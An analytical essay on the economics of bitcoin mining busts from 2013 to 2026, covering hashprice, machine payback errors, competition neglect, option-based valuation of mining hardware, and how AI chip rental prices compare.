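In the spring of 2021 the Chinese government banned mining in China, then the largest centre of mining. The hash rate, estimated from difficulty, fell 45 per cent, from 179 EH/s in mid-May to 98 EH/s in mid-July. Harper and Farahani (2026), in *Bitcoin Difficulty Is Down Year Over Year for the Second Time Ever*, call this a clean supply shock, in which owners unplugged machines, moved them and plugged them in again elsewhere. Difficulty passed its old peak after 253 days.

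Until then, miners outside China divided the rewards among far fewer machines while bitcoin rose toward a record of about $69,000 in November. *2022 Bitcoin Mining Year in Review*, by Harper, Mellerud and Balmy Investor, reports that hashprice averaged $314.61 per PH/s per day in 2021 and reached $412.57. Machine prices also set records, although technical progress had made hash rate cheaper in every previous year. The latest models still cost $101.04 per TH/s at the start of 2022, so buyers were paying nearly three times the July 2018 price for a newer but broadly similar product.

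Hashprice then fell almost continuously, from $246.86 on 1 January 2022 to $55.94 in November, when the failure of the exchange FTX pushed bitcoin down to about $16,000. Prices for the latest machines ended the year at $14.88 per TH/s, down 85 per cent. Prices fell by 87 per cent for middle-aged machines and 82 per cent for old ones.

Machine prices fell further than mining revenue because owners had to pay for electricity out of that revenue, and electricity was getting more expensive. An Antminer S19 Pro, a leading model that ran at 110 TH/s on 3,250 watts, brought in about $27 a day on 1 January. Power cost $4.29 a day at 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a rate in the range Harper and colleagues give for a reasonable hosting contract before that year's energy inflation, so the owner kept nearly $23. At the November low, the machine brought in $6.15 a day, and an owner who had signed a new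 contract at 8.5 cents lost money because power cost $6.63. The machine's price fell from about $11,100 in January to about $1,640 by December.

Miners nevertheless increased the hash rate by 41 per cent in 2022. Listed mining companies expanded as fast as they could, mostly with machines they had ordered in 2021, and their share of the network rose from 14 to 19 per cent, which implies that they supplied roughly a third of the year's growth. (Harper and colleagues also report growth of 59 per cent for listed miners and 19 per cent for private ones, but those rates would give total growth of only about 25 per cent, so they must be measured on a different basis.) The explanation that miners were installing machines they had already ordered is therefore well supported for listed companies, but only a reasonable guess for the rest.

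Bitcoin miners took in $9.55 billion in revenue in 2022, nearly double their revenue in each of the years 2018, 2019 and 2020. But they had built far more capacity, at much higher prices, than that revenue could support.

Several large companies failed as a result. Compute North, which housed machines for other miners, filed for bankruptcy in September. Core Scientific, one of the largest listed miners, warned in October that it might run out of cash by the end of the year. It filed for bankruptcy on 21 December, with its shares down 99 per cent. Greenidge Generation, a power-plant operator that had funded its move into mining with expensive loans secured on its machines, avoided bankruptcy, but its shares fell 98 per cent. Most listed companies that only mined bitcoin lost 90 per cent or more of their market value.

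Ethereum miners, by contrast, lost all their income from Ethereum because its developers replaced mining on 15 September 2022 with proof of stake, a system in which people who lock up coins maintain the ledger. Ethereum miners had earned $8.87 billion that year before the change, almost as much as Bitcoin miners earned in the whole year. They could still use their graphics cards to mine smaller currencies, but those together paid a small fraction of what Ethereum had, and income fell further as miners switched to them.

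The developers had announced this change years ahead but repeatedly postponed it, so buyers knew the income would end but not when. Many sold their cards while prices were falling. Nvidia took about $1.2 billion in inventory charges in the quarter that ended in July 2022, but demand had also weakened in general, and the company said it couldn't work out how much mining had contributed.

### 2024–26: record lows and a shrinking network

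The April 2024 halving cut the number of new coins from 900 to 450 a day. At the coin price then, about $64,000, hashprice before fees fell from roughly $93 to $47.

In the eighteen months after the halving, miners as a group earned almost nothing extra per machine, even though bitcoin's price rose by 78 per cent to an average of about $114,200 in October 2025. The hash rate rose by 73 per cent over the same period, and hashprice before fees was $48. Hashrate Index's *2025 Bitcoin Mining Year in Review* reports that the network passed 1,000 EH/s in September 2025, and that prices of old machines fell significantly that year while those of newer ones held up better. Bitcoin set a record of $124,485 in October, but Harper and colleagues report that average hashprice fell by 6.9 per cent that month because difficulty rose by 8.4 per cent.

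After that the coin price took over. Harper and Farahani, in *Hashprice At All Time Lows*, describe a fall averaging 1 per cent a day from 6 October to 22 November 2025, when hashprice reached the first of several new lows:

| Date | Hashprice, per PH/s per day | Bitcoin price | Hash rate implied by difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 November 2025 | $35.06 | $84,300 | 1,090 EH/s |
| 24 February 2026 | $27.89 | about $63,700 | 1,034 EH/s |
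| 6 June 2026 | $27.74 | $60,800 | 995 EH/s |
| 29 November 2026 | $25.93 | about $59,500 | 1,039 EH/s |
| 6 December 2026 | $19.04 | about $43,700 | 1,039 EH/s |

The coin prices marked "about" are calculated from the hashprice and the difficulty. All the hashprices are daily settlements except the last, which is an intraday reading. Intraday readings can fall below the settlement. For example, Bitcoin News reported $34.49 for 21 November 2025.

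Hashprice recovered briefly between these dates, rebounding from $31.63 to $39.33 in August 2026 along with the bitcoin price, according to Harper, Dorey and colleagues in *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series — August 2026*. The record low of 29 November had a different cause from the others. Bitcoin was only about 2 per cent cheaper than on 6 June, but miners were running over 4 per cent more hash rate, so returning machines accounted for more than half of the drop in hashprice since June.

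The December fall came entirely from the price of bitcoin. Difficulty has been fixed since 27 November and will stay fixed until about 11 December, so only the price and fees in the formula could change. Bitcoin owners sold at a combined loss of $5 billion in a single day and $9 billion over two days (Belov, 2026, *Bitcoin Realized Losses Hit $5 Billion in a Single Day*).

A hashprice of $19.04 leaves few machines worth running. A machine that uses E joules per terahash needs E kilowatts to supply 1 PH/s, or 24 × E kilowatt-hours a day. At five cents per kilowatt-hour that costs $1.20 × E, so the least efficient machine that can pay its power bill is

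E = hashprice ÷ 1.20

In November 2025 the break-even limit was about 29 joules per terahash. At a hashprice of $19.04, it is just under 16. Bitmain's S21 XP uses 13.5 and, by Belov's figures, earns 77 cents a day after electricity, before repairs, cooling or the cost of the machine. The next adjustment will probably lower mining difficulty by about 6.6 per cent, which would raise hashprice to only $20.40 if the coin price stayed the same.

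### How far did the hash rate fall?

Published figures for the decline range from 8 to 20 per cent. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* reports that by late July 2026 difficulty was down 19.9 per cent from its peak but hash rate only about 12 per cent, at 868 EH/s. The analysis firm Glassnode puts the fall over the year to November at about 8 per cent, according to a Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). Meanwhile EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) has the 30-day average close to 1,100 EH/s in late October, which would mean hardly any fall at all. Difficulty accounts for most of the disagreement:

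| Difficulty set on | Difficulty, trillions | Implied hash rate | Below the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 October 2025 | 155.97 | 1,116 EH/s | – |
| 14 June 2026 | 124.93 | 894 EH/s | 19.9% |
| 25 July 2026 | 126.23 | 904 EH/s | 19.1% |
| 29 October 2026 | 148.36 | 1,062 EH/s | 4.9% |
| 14 November 2026 | 134.82 | 965 EH/s | 13.6% |
| 27 November 2026 | 145.09 | 1,039 EH/s | 7.0% |

The 19.9 per cent figure is correct for June, not July. The 12 per cent fall to 868 EH/s assumes a starting point of about 986 EH/s, well below the real peak of 1,116, from which the fall would be 22 per cent. Glassnode's 8 per cent fall compares one November with another, after much of the loss had reversed, and is close to the fall of about 7 per cent in average difficulty. The late October figure of nearly 1,100 EH/s looks slightly high, since the blocks mined in that fortnight imply 1,062. So miners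 took about a fifth of the network offline between late October 2025 and June 2026, brought back three-quarters of that by October, and have since been switching machines on and off as the coin price moves.

Much of the 2026 decline was temporary. Difficulty fell by 11.2 per cent in February and rose by 14.7 per cent at the next adjustment. It fell by 7.8 per cent in March, and Harper and colleagues found that miners were back within about 48 hours. ViaBTC, a large pool, had dropped from about 102 EH/s to 72.5 and returned to 103 in the week of the adjustment. Each cut in difficulty made marginal machines worth switching back on, which raised difficulty again.

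The 10.1 per cent cut in June also had a seasonal cause. The Texas grid operator charges large users for transmission according to how much power they draw in the busiest quarter-hour of each summer month, so miners there shut down on hot afternoons. Harper, Dorey and colleagues report in *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series — June 2026* that more than half of the lost hash rate returned at the next adjustment, even though hashprice was back under $31. They attribute the rest of the loss to older machines, which earned about $40 per megawatt-hour of electricity when the average miner was paying about $46.

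The longer decline is harder to explain. Harper and Farahani attribute it to poor mining income, the move of money and power connections into AI, and smaller causes such as the war in Iran, which removed about 7 EH/s. They don't estimate how much the first two contributed. The move to AI can't explain the low hashprice, though, because every miner who leaves raises the income of those who stay.

The forward market, where miners sell future hash rate at a price fixed today, forecast the quantity of machines well. At the end of June, its prices implied a hash rate of about 1,031 EH/s and a bitcoin price of about $60,000 in November. The actual hash rate was 965 to 1,039 EH/s, and bitcoin was worth $59,864 on 27 November. The close match on price was partly luck, since bitcoin had been above $81,000 at the end of October and was worth about a quarter less nine days later.

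Few miners have gone bankrupt so far. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) reports that most of the listed miners tracked by the publication TheMinerMag had total costs above their revenue in December 2025. They raised cash by selling more than 32,000 bitcoin in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20,000 in the worst quarter of 2022. Many have also moved into AI hosting. Core Scientific, which came out of bankruptcy in January 2024, plans to stop its own mining by the end of 2026, EconoTimes reports.

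### How much of each fall came from the coin price?

In 2022 hashprice fell by a factor of 4.4. Bitcoin's price fell by a factor of 2.9 and the hash rate rose by a factor of 1.5, and the two multiply to give 4.4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each cause gets a share:

share due to the coin price = log 2.9 ÷ log 4.4 ≈ 72 per cent

The same calculation works for all four busts.

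| Period | Bitcoin price | Hash rate | Hashprice, per PH/s per day | Share due to coin price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2013 – December 2014 | $1,130 to $320 | 5.1 to 291 PH/s | $800,000 to $4,000 | 24% |
| December 2017 – December 2018 | $19,100 to $3,250 | 11.4 to 40.4 EH/s | $3,000 to $145 | 58% |
| January – November 2022 | $47,000 to $16,000 | 174 to 264 EH/s | $246.86 to $55.94 | 72% |
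| October 2025 – 6 December 2026 | $114,200 to $43,700 | 1,069 to 1,039 EH/s | $48.47 to $19.04 | all |

Added machines had less effect in each successive cycle, because chips improve more slowly than they did in 2013 and a network of a million petahashes is much harder to double than one of five petahashes. In the latest bust the hash rate fell slightly, which reduced the harm to the miners who stayed.

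However, the choice of dates favours the coin price, because each period starts when bitcoin was at or fairly near a high. Over a longer period the answer reverses. Between December 2017 and 6 December 2026 bitcoin's price more than doubled, from $19,100 to about $43,700. Two halvings cut the daily supply of new coins to a quarter, miners raised the hash rate 91-fold, and hashprice fell from about $3,000 to $19.04. Someone who bought a machine in 2017 and correctly predicted that bitcoin's price would double in nine years would still have seen the machine's daily revenue fall by more than 99 per cent.

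The lag between the peak in coin price and the peak in mining difficulty has also shortened. It was about a year in 2013–14, ten months in 2017–18 and about a year in 2021–22, because machines miners had ordered during the boom kept arriving. In 2025 it was three weeks. Miners had entered that downturn with hashprice already close to record lows, so they had less reason to have large orders outstanding, and they had another use for their electricity.

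The losses fell on different groups in each bust. In 2014, they ruined manufacturers and the customers who had paid them in advance. In 2018, the largest known losses were on unsold stock at Bitmain, GMO and Nvidia's distributors. In 2022, mining companies failed, along with some of the businesses that housed their machines.

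## Why did buyers of mining machines expect too much?

Buyers usually judged a mining machine by its payback period, which is its price divided by its current daily profit. Yaish and Zohar (2023), in *Correct Cryptocurrency ASIC Pricing*, found that the eight leading mining-calculator websites all used this method, with the coin price and the network's hash rate held constant for the machine's whole life. In the boom that ended in 2022, this method made very expensive machines look like reasonable purchases.

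### What happened to a machine bought in January 2022?

Harper, Mellerud and colleagues, in *2022 Year In Review*, give the prices needed to follow one purchase through the year. On 1 January 2022 a new machine cost about $101 per TH/s, and hashprice was $246.86 per PH/s per day, or 24.7 cents per TH/s. Suppose the machine draws 30 watts per TH/s and its owner pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Power then costs 4.3 cents a day, so

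daily profit = 24.7 − 4.3 = 20.4 cents

payback period = $101 ÷ $0.204 ≈ 500 days

Hashprice never returned to that level during the year, and it averaged $123.88. Average revenue was 50 per cent below the January level, but because the power bill stayed the same, average profit was 60 per cent below it, at 8.1 cents per TH/s a day. Over the year the machine earned about $29 per TH/s after power. The owner could then resell it for about $15 per TH/s, recovering a total of $44 out of $101.

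Keeping the machine looked no better. Hashprice ended the year near $60, at which the machine made 1.7 cents a day. The owner still had $72 to recover, which would have taken almost twelve years at that rate.

Most owners did worse than this, because the calculation assumes cheap power, no downtime and immediate sale of the coins. At 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a common hosting rate by the end of 2022, the machine would have earned $23 over the year instead of $29. A machine that took a month to deliver and install also missed January, when hashprice was near its highest. Marathon, a large listed miner, had trouble getting its machines running after its host, Compute North, went bankrupt.

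Owners who held their coins did even worse. Over the year the machine mined about 0.00156 bitcoin per TH/s. An owner who sold each day's coins received about $45 per TH/s before paying for power. One who kept them until 31 December, when a bitcoin cost about $16,500, had coins worth $26 per TH/s, only $10 more than the power bill.

Many listed miners had a policy of holding their coins in 2021, when the price was rising and they could pay their bills by borrowing or issuing shares. In June 2022, as bitcoin fell from $30,000 to $20,000, they sold 14,024 coins, more than three times what they mined that month. Harper and colleagues describe these as forced sales to cover loans and running costs.

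### How much of the error was about rivals?

A static payback calculation contains two forecasts, one of the coin price and one of the hash rate. Measuring hashprice in bitcoin removes the effect of the coin price, because hashprice then changes only with hash rate and fees. It was about 0.00528 bitcoin per PH/s per day at the start of 2022 and averaged 0.00426 over the year. If bitcoin had kept its January price of about $46,750, average hashprice would have been about $199 per PH/s per day.

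| Assumption about 2022 | Earned after power, per TH/s |
| --- | --- |
| Coin price and hash rate both stay at their January levels | $74 |
| Coin price stays the same, hash rate grows as it did | $57 |
| Both change as they did | $29 |

The fall in the coin price cost the buyer $28 in the first year, and the growth in hash rate cost $17. But the growth in hash rate alone would have spoiled the investment. Miners had raised the hash rate to about 620 EH/s by the April 2024 halving. If bitcoin had stayed at $46,750, the machine would have earned roughly $90 by then, and after the halving its revenue wouldn't have covered the cost of its power. The $90 is probably an overestimate, since a higher coin price would have attracted more miners.

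Some buyers who paid $101 may have expected revenue to fall from January's level. Ignoring interest, a machine bought at that price breaks even if hashprice falls steadily by no more than about 37 per cent a year. A steady fall of 37 per cent was a defensible forecast. Hashprice fell by an average of 38 per cent a year, to $38.57 at the end of November 2025. A buyer who made this forecast would have been nearly right about the November 2025 hashprice but would still have lost heavily, because most of the fall came in the first year, when the machine should have earned the most.

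### Did buyers overlook what their competitors were ordering?

Competition neglect is the tendency to underestimate how much competitors will invest. L'Huillier, Lopez and Singh (2025), in *A Behavioral Foundation for the Investment Wedge*, built it into a model of a whole economy and found that firms invest too much at first and too little later.

The best-known evidence comes from shipping. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), by Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson, studied the returns from owning dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as coal and grain. Shipping resembles mining in that a new ship earns whatever the market pays when it is finished, and by then everyone else's new ships are arriving too. The paper found that when ships were earning a lot, owners paid high prices for them and ordered many more, and that returns afterwards were low.

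Greenwood and Hanson attributed the low returns that followed shipping booms to two mistakes. Shipowners expected strong demand to last longer than it did, and they underestimated how many ships their competitors would order in response. In the model Greenwood and Hanson fitted to the data, fairly small mistakes of this kind were enough to produce very large swings in ship prices and orders. The pattern is hard to reconcile with owners who forecast their competitors' orders accurately, although low returns after a boom don't by themselves prove a mistake, since investors may accept lower returns when they feel confident.

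The evidence from container shipping is more mixed. *Optimal competitive capacity strategies* (Li, Zuidwijk and de Koster, 2023) describes an arms race of nearly two decades in which carriers kept adding capacity, many suffered huge losses and some went bankrupt. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis, tested for the two mistakes that Greenwood and Hanson identified. It supports the first, since buyers valued ships as though high earnings would last much longer than they did. It rejects the second, competition neglect, because although heavy investment tended to precede low returns, the relationship wasn't statistically significant. An insignificant result in one sample is weak evidence against competition neglect, but it suggests that the first mistake is easier to detect.

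Much of the information about rival miners was public. Harper and colleagues compare seven listed miners' stated goals for the end of 2022 with what they achieved. The goals add up to about 80 EH/s, nearly half of what the entire network was running in January 2022. All listed miners together had only 24 EH/s at the end of 2021. The seven reached about 45 EH/s, so someone who believed their announcements would have expected too much competition from them.

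The companies may also have had reasons to buy other than a bad forecast. Harper and colleagues attribute the expansion to cheap capital, because in 2021 listed miners could raise huge sums for new machines from shareholders who wanted growth. Private miners couldn't raise money that way and ordered less. A manager whose shareholders reward expansion may order machines even while doubting the machines will be profitable.

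Firms may also put too little effort into forecasting. *A game of competitive investment* models firms that share a total return in proportion to their capacity, much as miners do, and that can put effort into estimating the size of the market before they invest. The model offers an explanation for why overcapacity recurs and why companies often skip the demand studies they are supposed to carry out.

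*To Mine or Not to Mine?* (2020) calls miners' behaviour after the 2017 bubble irrational because they did not adjust their strategy to price levels. That may be too harsh, since it can be sensible to keep running a machine that is already paid for, and a miner who ordered during the boom may have been unable to cancel.

### Did buyers do better in other months?

One bad year isn't enough to tell whether buyers generally expect too much, because a 65 per cent fall in the bitcoin price would have made almost any forecast wrong. Luxor's analysts calculated returns for several other purchase dates.

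Harper and Vera, in *2021 Year-End Report*, looked at four models bought in December 2020 and switched on at the start of January. With power at 6 cents and no downtime, the time to pay back was:

| Machine | Payback in dollars | Payback in bitcoin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antminer S9 (oldest) | 78 days | 116 days |
| Whatsminer M20 | 206 days | 300 days |
| Whatsminer M30 | 214 days | 343 days |
| Antminer S19 | 272 days | not within the year |

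All four machines were good purchases in dollars. The old S9 recovered its price fastest because it was cheap, although it also had the least working life left. The last column covers a miner who paid for the machine in bitcoin and wanted the same number of coins back. A buyer of the S19 didn't get them back in 2021, and would have done better over that year by keeping the bitcoin. Much of the apparent return on mining hardware came from the rise in bitcoin's price.

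In the following year's review, Harper and colleagues repeated the exercise for an Antminer S19j Pro bought on the first day of each month in 2021 and 2022. They assumed the machine started mining a month after purchase, and compared its actual payback period with the one a buyer would have calculated from hashprice on the day it was switched on.

The simple calculation was too pessimistic in January and February 2021, because the bitcoin price kept rising. It made the payback period look far too short for purchases in April, August, October and November 2021, when hashprice was very high. The best times to buy were the first three months of 2021, and then July and August, when China's ban had pushed machine prices down. Machines bought from September to December 2021 would have recovered at most 65 per cent of their cost by February 2024, and none bought in 2022 would have paid for itself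 by then.

Harper and colleagues conclude that miners should never estimate payback from current hashprice, but their evidence is strongest for purchases made in late 2021. They used their own model to project returns after December 2022, and a machine bought that month had only about thirteen months to pay for itself before the cut-off. Hashprice was about $93 just before the April 2024 halving, so people who bought at the bottom may have done considerably better than projected.

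Machine prices explain much of the pattern. Buyers did best when machines were cheap relative to what the machines later earned, and sellers raised prices when hashprice was high. Harper and colleagues estimate that a machine bought in December 2022 would have had to cost about $5 per TH/s, a third of its actual price, to match the returns of early 2021.

### Could miners have sold their revenue in advance?

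With a hashprice forward, a miner might sell 30 days of hash rate in advance at $60 per PH/s per day. If hashprice averages $50 over those days, the buyer pays the miner the $10 difference, and if it averages $70, the miner pays the buyer $10. Luxor introduced these contracts in late 2022, too late for anyone who bought a machine that January. Until then, miners had mainly bitcoin futures to hedge with, which protect against a lower coin price but not against more machines joining the network.

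Harper and colleagues calculated how the contracts would have performed if miners had been able to trade them every day for the previous five years. They priced each contract at the previous day's hashprice and compared that with the average hashprice over the next 30, 60, 90, 120 or 180 days. Hashprice fell on average, which they attribute mainly to rising difficulty. The 30-day average ranged from about 46 per cent below the starting level to more than 60 per cent above it, and results for longer contracts varied more.

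This supports the case against static payback, since a forecast of unchanged hashprice would have been too high on average. But the test began in November 2017, during a boom, and ended in November 2022, when hashprice was around its record low, so a downward drift was almost certain. The daily contracts also overlap, and five years contain only about 60 separate 30-day periods. Luxor sells these forwards, so it had an interest in showing miners why they might want them.

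The test also does not show that miners would have made money by selling forwards, because real buyers might have expected the drift and offered less. Harper and colleagues provide some evidence from later trading. They compared mining at the daily rate with regularly selling hash rate in advance over the year to November 2025. Miners who sold five months ahead for bitcoin would have received 9.7 per cent more coins. Those who sold for dollars would have received 3.4 per cent less on average, because the bitcoin price rose over much of that period.

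The bitcoin contracts are more revealing because the coin price doesn't affect them. If sellers gained, buyers must have expected slower hash rate growth or higher fees than they got. So even traders who specialized in forecasting hashprice seem to have underestimated the competition. However, the data cover only one year and exclude trading costs, and low fees account for part of the difference.

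Traders didn't foresee the next fall in the coin price either. In November 2025 Harper and Farahani reported that forwards implied an average hashprice of $36 over the next six months, but by late February hashprice had fallen below $28.

### What is a mining machine worth?

Yaish and Zohar argue that the usual calculations also handle risk badly. They treat a mining machine as a bundle of options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy something at a fixed price on a future date, without any obligation to do so. The owner of a mining machine has a similar choice at every moment: pay for electricity and receive coins, or switch off and pay nothing. Each opportunity is therefore worth

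max( coins earned × coin price − electricity cost, 0 )

and the machine is worth the sum of all its opportunities, valued in advance. The difficulty is that nobody knows the future coin price.

In the example, a machine has only one opportunity to mine, tomorrow, when it can earn exactly one coin by using $250 of electricity. The coin costs $400 today and will cost either $800 or $200 tomorrow, with equal probability. For simplicity, there is no interest.

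A buyer using a static calculation values the opportunity at $400 − $250 = $150. A more careful buyer expects to make $550 if the price doubles and to leave the machine off if it halves, for an average profit of $275. Yaish and Zohar show that the correct price is $183⅓.

They get this price by copying the machine with coins and borrowed money. An investor puts in $183⅓, borrows another $183⅓ and buys eleven-twelfths of a coin for $366⅔. If the coin rises to $800, this holding is worth $733⅓, which leaves $550 after repaying the loan. If the coin falls to $200, the holding is worth $183⅓, which all goes to repaying the loan. In both cases the investor ends up with the same amount as the machine's owner, so nobody has reason to pay more than $183⅓ for the machine. Anyone who could sell the machine for $274 could buy the copy and keep about $91 without risk.

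A buyer who pays $275 for the machine, the average profit it brings in, pays too much. The coin is itself a risky investment with a high expected return, and the machine magnifies that risk, but at $275 the buyer earns nothing on average for taking it. Making the same bet by buying coins partly with borrowed money costs a third less.

Yaish and Zohar then applied the method to the Antminer S9, adjusting the mixture of coins and bonds as bitcoin's price changed. The S9's price on Amazon was higher than their estimate and closer to the value a buyer would calculate by assuming that bitcoin would continue its recent growth. They also compared spending $1,000 on S9s with investing $1,000 in the imitating portfolio on four dates between July 2016 and May 2019. In their more recent data, the portfolios cost less than the machines they imitated and earned more over two years, even after trading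 fees.

Several of Yaish and Zohar's assumptions made the machines look more valuable, including electricity at 3.5 cents and immediate delivery. In an earlier version of the paper, Yaish and Zohar (2020) calculated that a one-month delay could reduce a machine's value by 30 per cent. However, large miners may have paid less than Amazon's retail prices.

The portfolio also had an advantage that option theory doesn't explain. Yaish and Zohar built it using a forecast of the network's hash rate based on past growth. If miners added machines faster than forecast, the real S9 earned fewer coins, but the portfolio's returns didn't fall as a result. Part of its success may therefore come from avoiding competition that buyers of the machines had underestimated.

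### Does a volatile coin price make a machine worth more?

Yaish and Zohar find that a mining machine is worth more when the coin's price is more volatile, because the owner can limit the loss from a low price by switching the machine off, while the gain from a high price has no limit. They estimate that a machine bought in June 2019 would have been worth 16 per cent more if bitcoin had been as volatile as it was at its historical peak.

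In Prat and Walter's model, volatility deters buyers because entry by rivals cuts off the gains from a high coin price, while miners can't limit their losses by switching off their machines. In many other investment models, volatility deters buyers because they gain by waiting for more information, but here a miner who waited for a better deal would find that competitors had taken it.

These two assumptions can be added to Yaish and Zohar's example. Suppose rivals respond to any rise in the coin price by adding enough machines to hold the original machine's revenue at $400. If the coin doubles, the machine then earns half a coin, and its profit is $150 instead of $550. The table gives the opportunity's value for small, medium and large price swings, calculated by the same method of copying it with coins and a loan.

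| Coin price tomorrow | No new rivals, owner can switch off | Rivals enter, owner can switch off | Rivals enter, owner can't switch off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $600 or $267 | $150 | $70 | $70 |
| $800 or $200 | $183 | $50 | $17 |
| $1,200 or $133 | $238 | $38 | −$50 |

Greater volatility raises the machine's value if new rivals can't enter but lowers it if they can, even when the owner can switch the machine off. The static calculation gives $150 in every case, which is two to four times the machine's value when rivals can enter and the owner can switch it off.

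Yaish and Zohar assume that the network's hash rate is independent of the coin price, and they name this as a point for future work. Their result is reasonable over a period too short for rivals to get new machines, or when hashprice is so low that even a large rise wouldn't attract rivals. But most people buy machines when revenue has already reached the entry threshold and others are ordering too, so Prat and Walter's assumption about rivals is closer to the truth for them.

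## Is AI computing paid from a fixed prize, as mining is?

AI computing is not paid from a fixed prize. In March 2026, a one-year rental contract for an H100, Nvidia's main AI accelerator of 2023, cost about as much as in spring 2024, even though the supply of computing had multiplied. If mining capacity had grown that fast at a constant coin price, each machine would have lost most of its income. AI rental prices recovered because demand grew roughly as fast as supply, but demand may not keep up in the future.

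### How far does the rental price fall when capacity grows?

One demand curve can describe both industries:

Q = A × p^(−ε)

Q is the amount of computing that customers rent, p is the rental price and ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which Q rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. A stands for everything else that makes people want computing, including better models, new uses and investors' willingness to fund AI companies. At any moment builders have a certain capacity to rent out, and the price settles where customers take all of it:

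p = (A ÷ Q)^(1/ε)

total revenue = p × Q = A^(1/ε) × Q^(1 − 1/ε)

If ε is 1, the exponent on Q in the revenue formula is zero, so total revenue equals A however much computing there is. Mining works this way, with A as the reward pool. If A doesn't change, adding capacity raises revenue when ε is above 1 and lowers it when ε is below 1.

The table shows what happens when builders triple capacity. Each figure is a percentage of the starting level.

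| Elasticity | Price, A unchanged | Revenue, A unchanged | Price, A doubles | Price, A triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 44% | 100% |
| 1 (mining) | 33% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 58% | 173% | 82% | 100% |

With an elasticity of 2 and A unchanged, tripling the number of chips raises the industry's revenue by 73 per cent but cuts revenue per chip by 42 per cent. Whatever the elasticity, revenue per chip avoids falling only if A grows as fast as capacity.

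Elastic demand protects the income of existing chips even less under free entry. Suppose better hardware halves the revenue per unit of capacity needed to make new machines profitable. Miners double the hash rate and share the same total revenue. AI builders facing an elasticity of 2 quadruple their capacity and earn twice the total revenue. In both industries, an old machine loses half its income. Elasticity therefore determines how large the industry becomes, while the income of existing chips depends on whether demand grows faster than capacity and whether anything keeps competitors out.

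### What have rental prices done since 2023?

The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes two useful price series for the H100. The first is a composite index that averages prices from many clouds and gives hyperscalers more weight, as its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains. The second gives one-year contract prices from a monthly survey, with ranges that cover the middle half of the answers.

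| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

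Up to October 2025 this looks like mining, but with a slower decline. The midpoint of the contract price range fell by 43 per cent in about two years, or 24 per cent a year. The contract price then rose by 38 per cent in five months, although most observers had expected it to fall faster once Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, arrived in quantity.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the reversal to both demand and supply. People were using far more computing to generate images and video and to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Memory chips cost several times as much as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud operators delayed or dropped new projects. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it knows this market firsthand but has a commercial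 interest in it.

By February 2026 on-demand H100s had sold out, but the composite index had moved by only one cent. Clouds that rent chips on demand, without a contract, seldom change their posted prices, so customers first noticed the shortage when they found no chips to rent.

Price levels also vary widely between sources. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual neocloud deals, which stood at $2.74 in mid-October, with a median advertised price of $3.53. Nebius, a neocloud, had just raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Changes within one series are therefore more informative than comparisons between series.

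Chip rents were still rising in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that, outside the hyperscalers, monthly rents rose by 4.4 per cent for the A100 (a chip from 2020), 6.7 per cent for the H100 and 10.9 per cent for the B200, a Blackwell chip. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, which uses figures from the data company Silicon Data, puts the B200's short-term rent 28 per cent above its May level.

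Other reports from the end of that month suggest the opposite. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, and the publication ran *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* a few days later. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rental price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 and that Anthropic was returning chips. He adds that new curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may free up more capacity.

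Both sets of reports can be true, because a monthly average can rise even if prices fall in the last week or two of the month. SpaceX's reduced price was still above the $9.50 that Nebius charges for the B300, a faster Blackwell chip. So far the evidence fits the end of an extreme shortage better than a collapse, but a few weeks of data aren't enough to be sure.

The H100 figures also understate how much cheaper computing has become. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis's composite price for renting a B200 was $3.68 an hour. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per hour as an H100, so a customer who could use either paid about $1.60 for the work an H100 does in an hour.

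### How fast is demand growing, and does it respond to price?

If the price is the same at two dates, demand at a given price (A) must have grown exactly as much as the quantity of computing (Q), whatever the elasticity. The H100 contract price was about $2.35 in both the second quarter of 2024 and March 2026. Nobody publishes the total amount of computing on the market, but Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales rose from $22.6 billion in early 2024 to $75.2 billion two years later (cited in Wang and Chen, 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*). The newer chips also did more work per dollar. Demand at a given price must therefore have grown several-fold, though probably somewhat more slowly than supply, because newer chips rent for less per calculation.

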